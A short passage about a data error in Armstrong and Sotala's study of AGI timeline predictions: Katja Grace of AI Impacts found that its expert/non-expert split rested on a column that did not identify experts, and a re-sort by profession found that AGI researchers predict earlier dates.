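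The paper's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, rested on an error. The finding had seemed to mean that expertise was useless here. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. A computer scientist who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by profession, people working specifically on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. This may be because they know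 more about it, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.
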